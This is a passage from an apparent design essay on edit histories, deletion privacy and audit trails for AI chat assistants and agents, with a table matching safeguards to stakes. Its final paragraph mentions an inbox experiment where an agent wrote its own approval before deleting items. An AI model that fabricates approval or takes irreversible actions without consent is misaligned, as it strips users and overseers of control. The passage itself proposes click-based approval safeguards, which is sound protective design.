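In the toy chain, however, the erased figure is easy to recover, since 67 − 7 = 60. Nobody can run a real hash function backwards like this, but someone who had the fingerprint of "Notice period: 60 days" could try the same sentence with every number from 1 to 365 and find the match almost instantly. To prevent this, the service can add a long random number to each entry before calculating its fingerprint, and destroy that number along with the text. *aiAuthZ* presents erasure and an unbroken history as compatible, but erasing short entries this way is safe only with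 a precaution like this.

Even a blank entry reveals that someone deleted something. Minaei, Mondal and Kate (2020) study this as "deletion privacy" in *My Friend Wanted to Talk About It and I Didn't*. If the tenant had removed a message about being afraid of her partner, a line reading "message deleted on 2 March" could prompt the questions she was trying to avoid. The chat screen should therefore show nothing, and only an auditor with a good reason should be able to see the marker.

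### Matching the record to the stakes

In Deltarune's forum thread about ChatGPT's memory, one user proposed that paying customers should get pinned or editable memories, while a summary might be enough for free users. It seems better to base these protections on possible harm than on price, because someone on a free plan can lose a month's rent as easily as a subscriber can, and a subscriber asking for film recommendations needs very little protection.

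The scheme below combines features from several designs, and none of the works named in it proposes the whole.

| Use | Notice | Version log | Audit trail | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | Small mark, only if the meaning changed | Old version one click away, deleted with the chat | None beyond ordinary security logs | Yılmaz and colleagues; *Cognis* |
| Medical, legal or financial advice | Old and new text together, plus an alert if the user may have relied on the old one | Cause, author and the dates each version was true | Signed fingerprints, with a copy outside the company | Glassman and colleagues; *Reglos*; Xing and colleagues |
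| Agents that act | Request for approval before an action that can't be undone | Every instruction added, changed or dropped | Record of each action and compaction, out of the agent's reach | Ojewale and colleagues; *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*; *aiAuthZ* |

The hardest part is deciding which row a conversation belongs in. The tenant might begin by asking what to look for in a new flat and paste in her lease ten minutes later. A service could treat deadlines, doses, sums of money and anything the user has pinned as important wherever they appear. It would sometimes be wrong, but an unnecessary "was 60" takes only a second to read, and leaving out a necessary one could cost the tenant a month's rent.

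For advice, the service should send an alert only when it has some sign that the user relied on the old text, for example if she exported it, shared it or had the assistant put it in a letter. This test replaces the interviewees' criterion of popularity, which makes no sense for a private chat. The test also limits the number of alerts.

A log of deleted emails doesn't bring them back, so agents need safeguards beyond a record. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that in high-risk settings the rules could require a recorded approval before a company puts a model into use. The same rule could apply to single actions, so that the software can't delete anything until the log contains the user's approval. The user has to give that approval with a click, because an agent can write an approval itself, as happened in the inbox experiment.
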